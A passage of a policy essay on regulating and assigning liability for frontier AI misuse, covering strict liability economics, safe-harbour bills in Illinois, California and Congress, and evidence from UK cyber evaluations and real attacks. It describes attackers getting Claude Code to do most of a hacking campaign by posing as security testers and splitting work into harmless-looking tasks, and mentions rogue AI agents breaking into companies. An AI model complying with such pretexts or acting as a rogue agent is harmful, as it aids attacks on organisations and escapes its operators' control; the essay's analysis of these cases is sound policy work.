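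In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI, much as American law regulates banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly. They warn that regulating either models or uses may fail to address the most distinctive risks of frontier development. Under their approach, a duty to test for dangerous abilities or guard against theft would apply to each new model a company develops. This would still be an AI-specific duty on developers, so even people who want modest rules do not all accept the argument for regulating uses.

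### Early rules and wrong guesses

Thierer contrasts a European habit of regulating first with an American habit of trying first. He credits the American approach for the success of the country's internet industry, which Congress largely left alone in the 1990s. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his principle of "permissionless innovation", under which experiments with a technology should go ahead unless it poses a concrete, near-term threat, while targeted laws deal with specific abuses. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025), Thierer asked Congress for a pause on premature AI regulation so that lawmakers could learn before they acted.

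Supporters of light-touch rules worry that early laws turn guesses into legal definitions that are hard to remove. Many frontier bills apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If engineers learn to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, the rule won't cover it, but will still cover larger models that may be harmless. Thierer's own example is a broad AI law that Colorado passed in 2024. Legislators voted to delay it before it took effect because of its costs and confusing provisions. The law shows how easily a legislature can draft badly, but it provides little evidence about rules on catastrophic misuse because it mainly concerns discrimination in decisions such as hiring.

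Waiting is also risky when a danger grows exponentially. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recall that some epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 as less prevalent than flu. They also point to the International Energy Agency, which repeatedly predicted that solar power's growth would level off, while the industry kept expanding by roughly 25% a year. In both cases, people who waited for the trend to become obvious were late.

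Thierer's principle also makes an exception for concrete, near-term threats, and he testified before the 2026 break-ins happened. Those incidents involved rogue AI agents rather than criminals, so they are not evidence that misuse has become common. They do show that models can break into real companies' systems, which makes the danger harder to call speculative. A law that lets each company write and publish its own safety plan also locks in fewer guesses than one that prescribes particular tests.

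### How liability can keep a useful model off the market

The economic case against strict liability is stronger than the complaint about blame. Extending the example of the developer with a $200 million safeguard shows why. Misuse of the model causes expected harm of $500 million a year without the safeguard and $250 million with it. Suppose the model also brings benefits worth $2 billion a year after its running costs. The developer keeps $400 million as profit, and customers and the wider public get the remaining $1.6 billion through benefits such as cheaper software and faster medical research.

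A developer that must pay for all the harm faces yearly costs of $450 million even if it installs the safeguard, which costs $200 million and leaves $250 million in expected damages. That is $50 million more than the developer earns, so it withholds the model. Society then loses $1.55 billion a year, the $2 billion in benefits minus the same $450 million. Economists call this over-deterrence, and it happens because the developer pays for all of the harm but receives only a fifth of the benefit.

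| Rule | What the developer does | Developer's expected yearly gain | Society's expected yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty and no liability | Releases the model without the safeguard | $400 million | $1.5 billion |
| Full strict liability | Withholds the model | $0 | $0 |
| Safeguard required, no further liability | Releases the model with the safeguard | $200 million | $1.55 billion |

A legal requirement to install the safeguard avoids the problem, as would negligence law if courts had the figures. The example therefore counts against strict liability, not duties in general, and even favours a duty over no duty by $50 million a year. But the light-touch camp can fairly point out that doing nothing wastes only $50 million a year on these numbers, while choosing the wrong kind of liability wastes $1.55 billion.

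Defenders of strict liability reply that the developer could raise its prices, since its customers gain far more than the missing $50 million and competitors under the same law would have to charge more too. This works for business customers, but not for people who use a free version or who benefit without being customers, such as a patient whose treatment arrives sooner. Defenders also argue that officials may not know which safeguard to require, whereas a liable company has a reason to find the best one itself.

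The result also depends on whether the developer can pay. A company that could pay only $20 billion of the disaster's cost would release the model, skip the safeguard and still make $200 million a year, so strict liability would not deter it enough.

The result depends most on how likely a disaster is. If the probabilities were five times higher, doing nothing would no longer be a cheap mistake. Expected harm would rise to $2.5 billion a year without the safeguard and $1.25 billion with it. Releasing the model without the safeguard would then leave society $500 million a year worse off, while releasing it with the safeguard would leave society $550 million a year better off.

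Short of withdrawing a model, a developer can remove useful features or limit who may use it. If victims win regularly in court, a16z expects developers to do this. That kind of over-deterrence is harder to notice than withdrawal because the model is still on sale.

### Costs that favour the largest companies

Complying with a rule often costs about the same whatever the size of the company. A $2 million audit would take 0.4% of a developer's revenue if it earns $500 million a year, and 20% if it earns $10 million. Thierer and a16z fear that start-ups will fall behind for this reason. a16z warns that lawsuits could have the same effect and create a "liability cartel" of the few companies rich enough to survive them. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, likewise predicts that special penalties for AI would favour well-resourced organisations over start-ups and nonprofits.

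Some critics also accuse the leading developers of wanting this. Huang said that some companies hope for regulations "to their advantage", according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), though he named none. The suspicion is reasonable, but a company's motive for supporting a rule doesn't determine whether the rule is good. The critics have interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and a16z's funds profit if start-ups do.

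Size thresholds address much of the complaint about paperwork. Most start-ups build on somebody else's model and stay far below 10^26 operations. For a company that does reach that level, an audit would add little to what it has already spent on computing. A young company about to cross the threshold would still have a problem, but lawmakers could reduce it by phasing duties in as revenue grows, as the Utah bill would have done in part.

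The threat of a huge liability award should frighten a start-up with $30 million less than it frightens a large rival, because the start-up has only $30 million to lose. The talk of a cartel therefore seems overstated on this point, unless the law also requires expensive insurance. The cost of defending a suit is a stronger objection, because a company has to pay its lawyers even if it wins, and a16z points out that many start-ups have no in-house lawyer. Its proposals for dismissing weak claims early are aimed at this problem, and a legislature could adopt some of them without capping what a careless frontier developer owes.

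### Defending the target

The remaining argument, from Narayanan and Kapoor, is that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model, because a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. A fraudster and a salesman may both ask for the same persuasive email, but a filter on the recipient's computer can check who sent it and where its links lead. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to build society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand attacks and recover from them.

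Under a resilient approach, the maker of the payment software in the $2 billion case would use AI to find the flaws before the criminals did. Once repaired, the software would be safe from that attack whichever model the criminals used. A limit on one company's model would protect nobody if the criminals could switch to a rival's. Resilience also gives defenders a reason to want wide access to capable models. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, signed a letter in July 2026 against over-restricting open-weight models.

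This argument is strong for many cyberattacks, but it has gaps. After a flaw is found, a small clinic may take months to install the repair, and criminals can attack in the meantime. Defenders would gain most from getting a new model before everyone else, which requires the developer to delay the general release. The argument is much weaker for biological attacks, because producing and distributing a new vaccine takes far longer than distributing a software update.

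Resilience also costs money, and a developer whose model raises the danger has little reason to contribute unless the law requires it. A government could both strengthen potential targets and place duties on developers. The argument for resilience therefore supports light-touch rules only if the money or effort spent on those duties would be better spent on strengthening targets.

### Shields or existing law

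Opponents of new regulation disagree about lawsuits under existing law. Some want protection from them. a16z rejects blanket immunity, but proposes a cap on damages and a deadline, counted from a product's release, for suing over it. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball observes that many innovative American industries grew up with limited liability, including rocket launches, COVID-19 vaccines and social media. He says software makers have had similar protection without a statute, because they disclaim responsibility in their contracts and lawyers have struggled to define careful programming. He fears that tort suits could halt the industry's dynamism, but doubts that this protection will last much longer for AI, or that it should.

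Others say that new regulation is unnecessary because developers are already liable. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made this argument on 13 September 2026 in response to calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told the companies that they face "massive product-liability exposure if your products enable a truly damaging cyberattack". He urged them to slow down on their own if they were worried, and to stop asking for an approval process that would supersede product liability. The word "enable" covers an attack by criminals as naturally as one by a rogue agent.

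Huang agreed ten days later. He said that companies that ask for regulation should not ask for relief from the rules they already face. He thinks there are already plenty of rules, and his advice in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* is to "apply" them. Treasury Secretary Bessent has said that AI firms asked for liability shields, but he did not name the firms. OpenAI's support for the Illinois safe harbour is firmer evidence that at least one developer wants such protection.

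Whether this second view is light-touch depends on what existing law requires. Ball calls the status quo "no liability", while Sacks sees massive exposure under the same legal system. Sacks's claim goes further than the law clearly does, since Ramakrishnan found that only negligence plainly applies to AI developers. The position in Europe will be clearer from 9 December 2026, when EU law will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. If Sacks is taken at his word, he wants American developers to face something closer to the European rule than to a16z's.

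American courts could still move in that direction. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), a man sued Snapchat's maker after a driver allegedly using the app's speed filter crashed into his car. The Georgia Supreme Court held that a maker's duty to design its product with care can extend to foreseeable misuse by somebody else. If other courts applied that reasoning to AI, a careless developer could owe the victims of the $2 billion attack a great deal. Sacks's approach would then be light in that officials would write no new rules, but companies would learn what the law required only from a jury after a disaster, and they could face far larger costs than those of the audits and reports he opposes.

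Relying on existing liability would leave victims with little if the courts refused to apply it to misuse. It is also hard to reconcile with the administration's own framework, which would stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct, such as a cyberattack that a criminal carries out with a model. Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) explains that the executive order behind the framework told the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto to help prepare it, and Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March. Anyone who opposes new regulation because liability already exists needs Congress to leave that liability in place, and would have good reason to want a statute confirming that it covers misuse.

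## The middle position: protection from lawsuits in exchange for safety duties

A statute could also offer developers a safe harbour, protecting them from some lawsuits if they meet specified safety duties. Developers would know in advance what they must do, and the public would get safety work that lawsuits alone might not produce.

### How the trade can produce more safety

The example of the $200 million safeguard, which cuts the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, shows how this could work. If the developer could pay at most $25 billion before going bankrupt, then under strict liability, skipping the safeguard would cost it $250 million a year in expected damages. Installing it would cost $200 million, plus $125 million in expected damages from the remaining risk, so the developer would save $75 million a year by skipping it.

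If a safe harbour protects any developer that installs the safeguard, the developer no longer faces the $125 million. Installing the safeguard then costs $200 million and skipping it still costs $250 million, so the developer installs it. Negligence law would have the same effect if courts always recognised when a developer had been careful, but a developer can't count on that. If it expects juries to blame it half the time despite the safeguard, skipping becomes slightly cheaper again.

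| Rule | Yearly cost with the safeguard | Yearly cost without it | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $325 million | $250 million | Skips it |
| Negligence, with juries blaming a careful company half the time | $262.5 million | $250 million | Skips it |
| Safe harbour for installing the safeguard | $200 million | $250 million | Installs it |
| Safe harbour for publishing safety documents that cost $2 million | $202 million | $2 million | Skips it |

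The trade works only if the safety standard is demanding. In the bottom row, the developer spends $2 million on documents and the public bears all $500 million a year of expected harm.

Even a demanding standard goes out of date. If engineers later find a $10 million measure that halves the remaining risk, a developer inside the safe harbour saves nothing by adopting it. Under strict liability, a developer that already had the safeguard would save $62.5 million a year in expected damages by adopting the same measure.

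A legislature that knows which safeguard it wants could require it without limiting victims' right to sue. Supporters of a safe harbour therefore have to explain why the public should give up lawsuits to get that safeguard. Their best reason is that strict liability can keep a useful model off the market, and a safe harbour would remove that danger. They also have a political reason, which is that companies will probably fight a requirement harder than an offer of legal protection.

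### What SB 3444 would give developers

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, on 4 February 2026. The bill would give frontier developers protection from lawsuits in exchange for safety duties. It covers any organisation that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing.

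The protection applies to "critical harm", which means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. A frontier model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer that had met the bill's publication requirements could be liable for such harm only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

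Suppose a terrorist uses a model to help make a pathogen that kills 300 people. The developer had published its safety plan and carried out the tests it described, but its testers overlooked a well-known way round the filters. Today the families could plausibly sue for negligence, if a court recognised that the developer owed them a duty. SB 3444 would end that claim, and any claim under product or strict liability, because the oversight was careless but not reckless. If the attack had killed or seriously injured only 99 people and done little damage to property, the families could still sue.

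Recklessness roughly means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk. A developer might lose its protection if its own tests had shown that the model could help make the pathogen and it released the model without safeguards. But the families would have to show that the developer recklessly caused the deaths, and the developer would reply that the terrorist caused them. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says SB 3444 sets the bar very low, because the law on highly dangerous activities typically disregards fault. Courts have not put frontier AI in that category, but the bill would protect developers even from the ordinary negligence claims that everyone else faces.

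### What developers would do in return

To earn this protection, a developer must publish two documents. A safety and security protocol summarises how the developer tests for critical harm, which results would count as dangerous, and how it reduces the risk and prevents theft of unreleased models. A transparency report summarises the model's test results and the developer's response to them.

The Illinois General Assembly bill sets no minimum standard for the testing or the safeguards. The protocol must state whether the developer will use outside assessors, so a company could satisfy that clause by saying it will use none. The protocol must summarise the actions the developer "may take" if a model crosses a danger threshold, which commits the developer to very little. The developer can redact trade secrets and other proprietary information, and the bill requires no audit of what remains.

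The developer must also have followed its protocol, but the text requires this only "prior to the release" of the model. Read literally, that would let a company promise to monitor accounts, stop doing so six months after release and keep its protection. This is a serious gap for misuse, because criminals usually get access to a commercial model only after its release.

Another gap is that a developer need not publish either document for an updated model if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference in abilities or risks from a model it has already evaluated. A court could later review whether that judgment was reasonable. But the developer may make that judgment without testing the updated model, and testing is most valuable when a model turns out to have abilities that nobody expected.

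Oddly, the definition of critical harm would also give a developer weaker protection for a cyberattack run by people than for a biological attack that killed thousands. In the $2 billion case, people spent weeks using the model to find flaws and write code. That is probably meaningful human intervention, and the attack involved none of the listed weapons, so the developer would get no protection. If the criminals had instead told an agent to raid payment systems on its own, the developer might be immune, even though its model would have done more of the attack. The drafters may simply have had rogue agents in mind.

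The bill offers two other routes to a developer that already has a similar protocol. It can agree to follow the safety requirements the European Union adopts under Article 56 of its AI Act. Or it can sign an agreement that gives a federal agency access to its models for research and testing, and lets the government publish information about its evaluations of released models. The federal route would at least involve outsiders. But the developer earns its protection by signing the agreement rather than by passing the tests, so an alarming result would not by itself remove the protection.

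Compliance with another state's "substantially similar" safety framework would also count. If a court accepted California's SB 53 as similar enough, the largest companies would gain immunity in Illinois for work that California already requires, and the public would give up its claims and get almost no additional safety in return.

### OpenAI's support and its retreat

OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team testified in favour, warning against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to PPC Land (2026). A company spokesperson said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill because of the legal protection it offered.

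The reaction to SB 3444 was hostile. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". Even Cunningham, its sponsor, told Politico that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, PPC Land reported.

Opponents also cited a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed an exemption. The figure comes from the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that supported a rival bill. *It’s just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that the group's policy director, Scott Wisor, told WIRED it had asked people "whether they think AI companies should be exempt from liability". As he described it, the question did not mention any safety duties in return. The poll is therefore good evidence that an unconditional exemption would be unpopular in Illinois, but it shows little about what people would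 think of an exemption that came with demanding safety duties.

OpenAI changed its position in May, when Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. She said the company had supported the bill as a step towards harmonised national standards, and that some people had taken its silence about the safe harbour as an endorsement.

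That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill. Its publication requirements are only conditions for the legal protection, so a company that did not want the protection would not have to publish anything. Without the safe harbour, the bill would contain almost nothing to support. Transformer also notes that Cunningham had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". Still, OpenAI's current position matters more for future legislation than its motives in April. The company now says it does not want this safe harbour, and it joined Anthropic in backing SB 315, the Illinois audit bill.

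SB 3444 then stalled. *AI Model Safety* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's official history of the bill, shows that the committee deadline was extended three times and that the bill returned to the Assignments Committee without a committee vote.

### The RISE Act and the missing professional

A federal bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), offers a narrower trade. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced it on 12 June 2025. It would protect developers from claims over an AI product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. According to the bill's findings, uncertainty about liability is holding back the responsible use of AI in professional work.

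The conditions are stricter than those in SB 3444. A developer must publish a technical description of the product and the instructions that shape its behaviour, including the hidden text the model receives before a user's question. It must also warn professionals about known limitations and ways the product fails. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. If it discovers a serious new type of failure, it has 30 days to update these documents. If it misses the deadline, it can lose its protection for later harm caused by the delay. The protection does not cover reckless or wilful misconduct.

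Lummis says the bill "doesn’t create blanket immunity for AI", which is a fair description. If a doctor relies on a faulty AI recommendation and injures a patient, the patient can still sue the doctor, who has a licence, a duty of care and usually insurance. The bill moves responsibility to someone who can check the model's output and can often pay for a mistake.

The criminals in the $2 billion case are not professionals serving a client, so the RISE Act would not protect the developer from lawsuits by the shops and clinics. Its approach would also be difficult to extend to misuse, because the law could shift responsibility only to criminals, who will not check their work and cannot pay. Any safe harbour for catastrophic misuse would need another source of money to compensate victims.

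### California's SB 813, before and after

California's SB 813 began as a more serious attempt to check what developers do. In the version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the state attorney general would choose the private bodies that would certify AI models and applications. According to Plural Policy, each body would need a plan for reducing high-impact risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

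According to LegiPlex's summary of the bill, the developer would have a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, but only if its model was still certified at the time of the injury. A certifier would have to withdraw approval from a model that no longer met its requirements. This is better than the Illinois approach because a developer that became careless after release could lose its protection. But while the model was certified, victims could lose even with proof that the developer had been careless.

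A later version of the bill weakened the legal protection by replacing the complete defence with a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, according to BillTrack50. A court would assume that the developer of a certified model had been careful, but victims could present evidence that it had not. Victims suing for negligence already have to prove carelessness, so the presumption would have changed much less than the original defence. The bill stalled in committee in May 2025. That October, Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of the bill's sponsor, Fathom, told Axios (*Bill spotlight*, 2025) that a refined version would change the type of legal protection.

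By January 2026 the bill's main provisions, as described in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), no longer included the legal protection. The technology trade group TechNet then complained that the plan lacked "clear incentives". The complaint was reasonable, because companies have much less reason to pay for a voluntary certificate that brings no legal protection. Opposition also came from outside the industry, from the Consumer Attorneys of California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

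Audits regained a small legal effect in July. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) sets out an amendment on their use in lawsuits, and the signed law includes a version of it. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failure to meet a standard does not create liability by itself.

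If the developer in the $2 billion case had gone through such an audit, it could use the audit as evidence of care, but the shops and clinics could still win by showing that the developer had ignored warnings. A court might well have admitted the audit even without the clause, so the clause mainly removes some doubt about whether audits are admissible. The state has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria for choosing the verification bodies, so the clause may have little effect before then.

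### What a fair trade would require

The California bill shows why a legislature should not rely on a certificate alone. If companies can choose among several private certifiers, a lenient one may attract more customers. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, which discusses the original bill, also urges caution about who decides whether companies are making a good-faith effort. The signed law addresses part of this problem by letting a verification body charge a developer the market rate but barring it from making its fee depend on the result.

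Finding qualified auditors may be harder. Four trade groups called the existing system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They were opposing another audit bill, so they had a reason to emphasise the problem. But a legislature cannot safely give up victims' claims in return for audits if few people know how to do the audits. It could begin with SB 813's modest rule, which lets a jury consider an audit, and offer stronger protection once auditors have shown they can find dangerous weaknesses.

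The standard must also cover work that reduces the danger of misuse, including testing each new model, fixing the weaknesses that tests reveal and watching for suspicious accounts after release. A developer that stops this work should lose its protection from lawsuits over later attacks. The standard should rise as safeguards improve, or companies will keep their protection by meeting an outdated one.

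Even a well-designed standard doesn't settle who pays after an attack. SB 3444 contains no compensation fund and no insurance requirement, so the families in the pathogen example would have to rely on the terrorist, their own insurance or public aid. PPC Land reported that Bullock suggested compulsory insurance for AI companies as a better step, partly because it would give insurers a reason to estimate the risks. American nuclear law already combines liability limits with insurance pools that the industry pays for. An insurance requirement would also make the trade more expensive for developers, so whether they accepted it would be a good test of how much they value legal certainty.

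A narrower trade would be easier to defend. A state that adopted strict liability for catastrophic harm could exempt developers that passed demanding outside audits, while still letting victims sue them for negligence. Those developers would avoid the rule most likely to keep a useful model off the market, but would still have to pay for harm caused by their carelessness. In most of the country today, negligence is the only claim victims clearly have, so a state can offer developers much less protection without leaving victims with nothing.

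## Evidence on cyber misuse: how much frontier models add

The amount of harm that a duty on developers could prevent depends on uplift, meaning how much models add to what attackers could do without them. Most of the evidence on cyberattacks does not measure this. Laboratories test what models can do by themselves. Security companies and governments report that attackers used a model, usually without knowing how well the attackers would have done without it. Records of losses seldom mention a model, and in rogue-agent incidents nobody intended an attack.

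### What models can do in tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many frontier models before their release. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates the attack would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

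AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview soon finished 6 of 10 attempts. It also became the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI first reported 2, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

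These networks were easy targets. The models started with access that a real attacker would first have to obtain, no security staff were watching, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

AISI then built a network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It announced on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had broken into the network in every completed run. Mathur gives the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The models had to recover an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, from the part of the network that held the company's research. According to Help Net Security's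 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
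| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but still no human defenders. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation, and a configuration mistake let the models pose as machines inside the network without having to break in from outside. The models ran without the cyber safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products. Even so, AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can probably do more than it observed (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

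Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, warned that the result does not show that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But Help Net Security reports that he also told British organisations that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some UK company networks on their own.

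OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had given a model the highest rating on its risk scale. In the 2025 version of that scale, OpenAI reserved the rating for models that could, for example, build working attacks on many hardened real-world systems without human help. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, was more cautious. It found that the model consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Astra was also hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion, succeeding 52% of the time on average, compared with 51% for Sol. That weakness would matter more in a real company than in Zero Energy, where no security staff were looking for intruders.

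AISI has also tried to measure how fast models are improving. It estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, or grew nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The private firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

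The direction of these estimates is more reliable than the exact figures. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and few timings of real people doing them. It also capped how much text a model could process on each task, because without the cap the best models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a limit.

None of these tests measures uplift, which is how much a model helps a human attacker. Measuring that for Astra would require comparing people who had the model with similar people who did not, which AISI did not do. A test of a model working alone could understate its value to a skilled criminal, who can step in when it gets stuck, or overstate it if the criminal already has good tools or can get the same help elsewhere. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched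 Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Mythos Preview may still be dangerous, but the similarity makes it harder for a victim to show that an attack depended on one company's model.

### What attackers have done with models

In November 2025, Anthropic gave the first detailed public account of a state handing most of a cyberattack to a model. It judged that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. It persuaded Claude that it was running legitimate tests for a security firm, and broke the attack into small tasks that looked harmless.

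Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. It scanned networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected logins and sorted stolen data. The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in. They also had to check Claude's results, because some of the logins it reported did not work and some of the information it presented as secret was public.

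Some outside security researchers doubted the account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would have let others look for the same intruders, and it had a commercial interest in showing how capable its model was. Critics also noted that the group mostly used common open-source hacking tools. These doubts do not show that the campaign didn't happen, but the 80% to 90% figure rests on Anthropic's word. Even if the figure is right, it reflects how the group divided the work between people and the model, and a well-funded state group might have broken into the same organisations without the model by using more staff.

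Google's cases from 2026 come a little closer to showing uplift. In May, the company said it had high confidence that criminals had used AI to help discover and exploit a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source tool. IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* reports that the flaw let them bypass two-factor authentication, and that Google worked with the tool's maker to disrupt a planned mass attack. In September, Google described a separate case in which an intruder already inside a victim's cloud systems gave a coding chatbot a prompt and a set of instructions. The resulting program collected thousands of logins in less than six hours without a person directing each step. Google added that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack on real targets.

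Attackers have since adopted tools that let a model direct ordinary hacking software. On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned about one such tool, ARTEX, a free program that its developer said was for authorised security testing. Criminals and states had used it since at least August, in some cases gaining privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* mentions the theft of about 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies continue to spread, as Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*.

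ARTEX can use many models. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese ones, above all DeepSeek's Flash models, because they were capable, cheap and had no observable guardrails when someone described the work as security testing. This finding supports both sides of the debate, because it suggests that guardrails deter attackers, but also that attackers switch to models without them, which an American law might not reach.

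But attackers have used American models too. A hacker used DeepSeek and Claude Code to break into the websites of more than 100 companies in September and October, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in *Hackerul care a spart peste 100 de site-uri cu AI*. A researcher estimated that the AI cost about $5,000, or $50 per break-in. The damage seems to have been modest where companies have described it. SharkNinja, which makes household appliances, said the intruder had reached only a separate site for product support.

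The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but says that attackers exploited old weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. The attacks became faster, more persistent and cheaper, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. In NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, Nicholas Butts of Microsoft likewise said that attackers still get in through flaws that have existed for years, then use AI to work faster and on a larger scale. Google's case from May is an exception, and the original research that AISI saw in Zero Energy suggests that more exceptions will follow.

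Counting cases gives only a rough idea of the trend. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online ledger of published reports, lists 80 attacks in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November in which attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. Of the 289 attacks it lists since 2023, AI assisted a human in 197 and ran the attack on its own in 25. The figure of 25 seems to conflict with Google's statement, though the compilers may count an attack as autonomous even when a person started it. They consider the use of AI confirmed in only about half of the 289 cases, and only 57 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers. Some of the increase may come from investigators looking harder.

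### Has a model caused a billion-dollar loss?

The theft from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026 is the nearest candidate. Hackers took more than $6.3 billion, and the exchange had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of it by early November. The remaining $3.5 billion, roughly, is still well above the usual $1 billion threshold. The FBI blamed North Korea.

The hackers used AI in an unusual way, by hijacking a system that Binance had installed and connected to its own network. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that they posed as recruiters and tricked an employee into installing malicious software. They then used his computer and the AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices, one of which held the permission that eventually let them into the system that approves transfers. Fakti.bg's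 *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* also describes Binance's findings as preliminary, and neither article identifies the model behind the tool or says whether the hackers could have succeeded without it.

If a frontier developer's model did run the tool, Binance would have difficulty blaming the developer, because Binance decided what the tool could access and its own employee let the hackers in. In the $2 billion case, by contrast, the criminals bought their access from the developer. The Binance theft shows that an AI tool can play a part in a catastrophic crime, but it is weak evidence that frontier models enable criminals to commit one.

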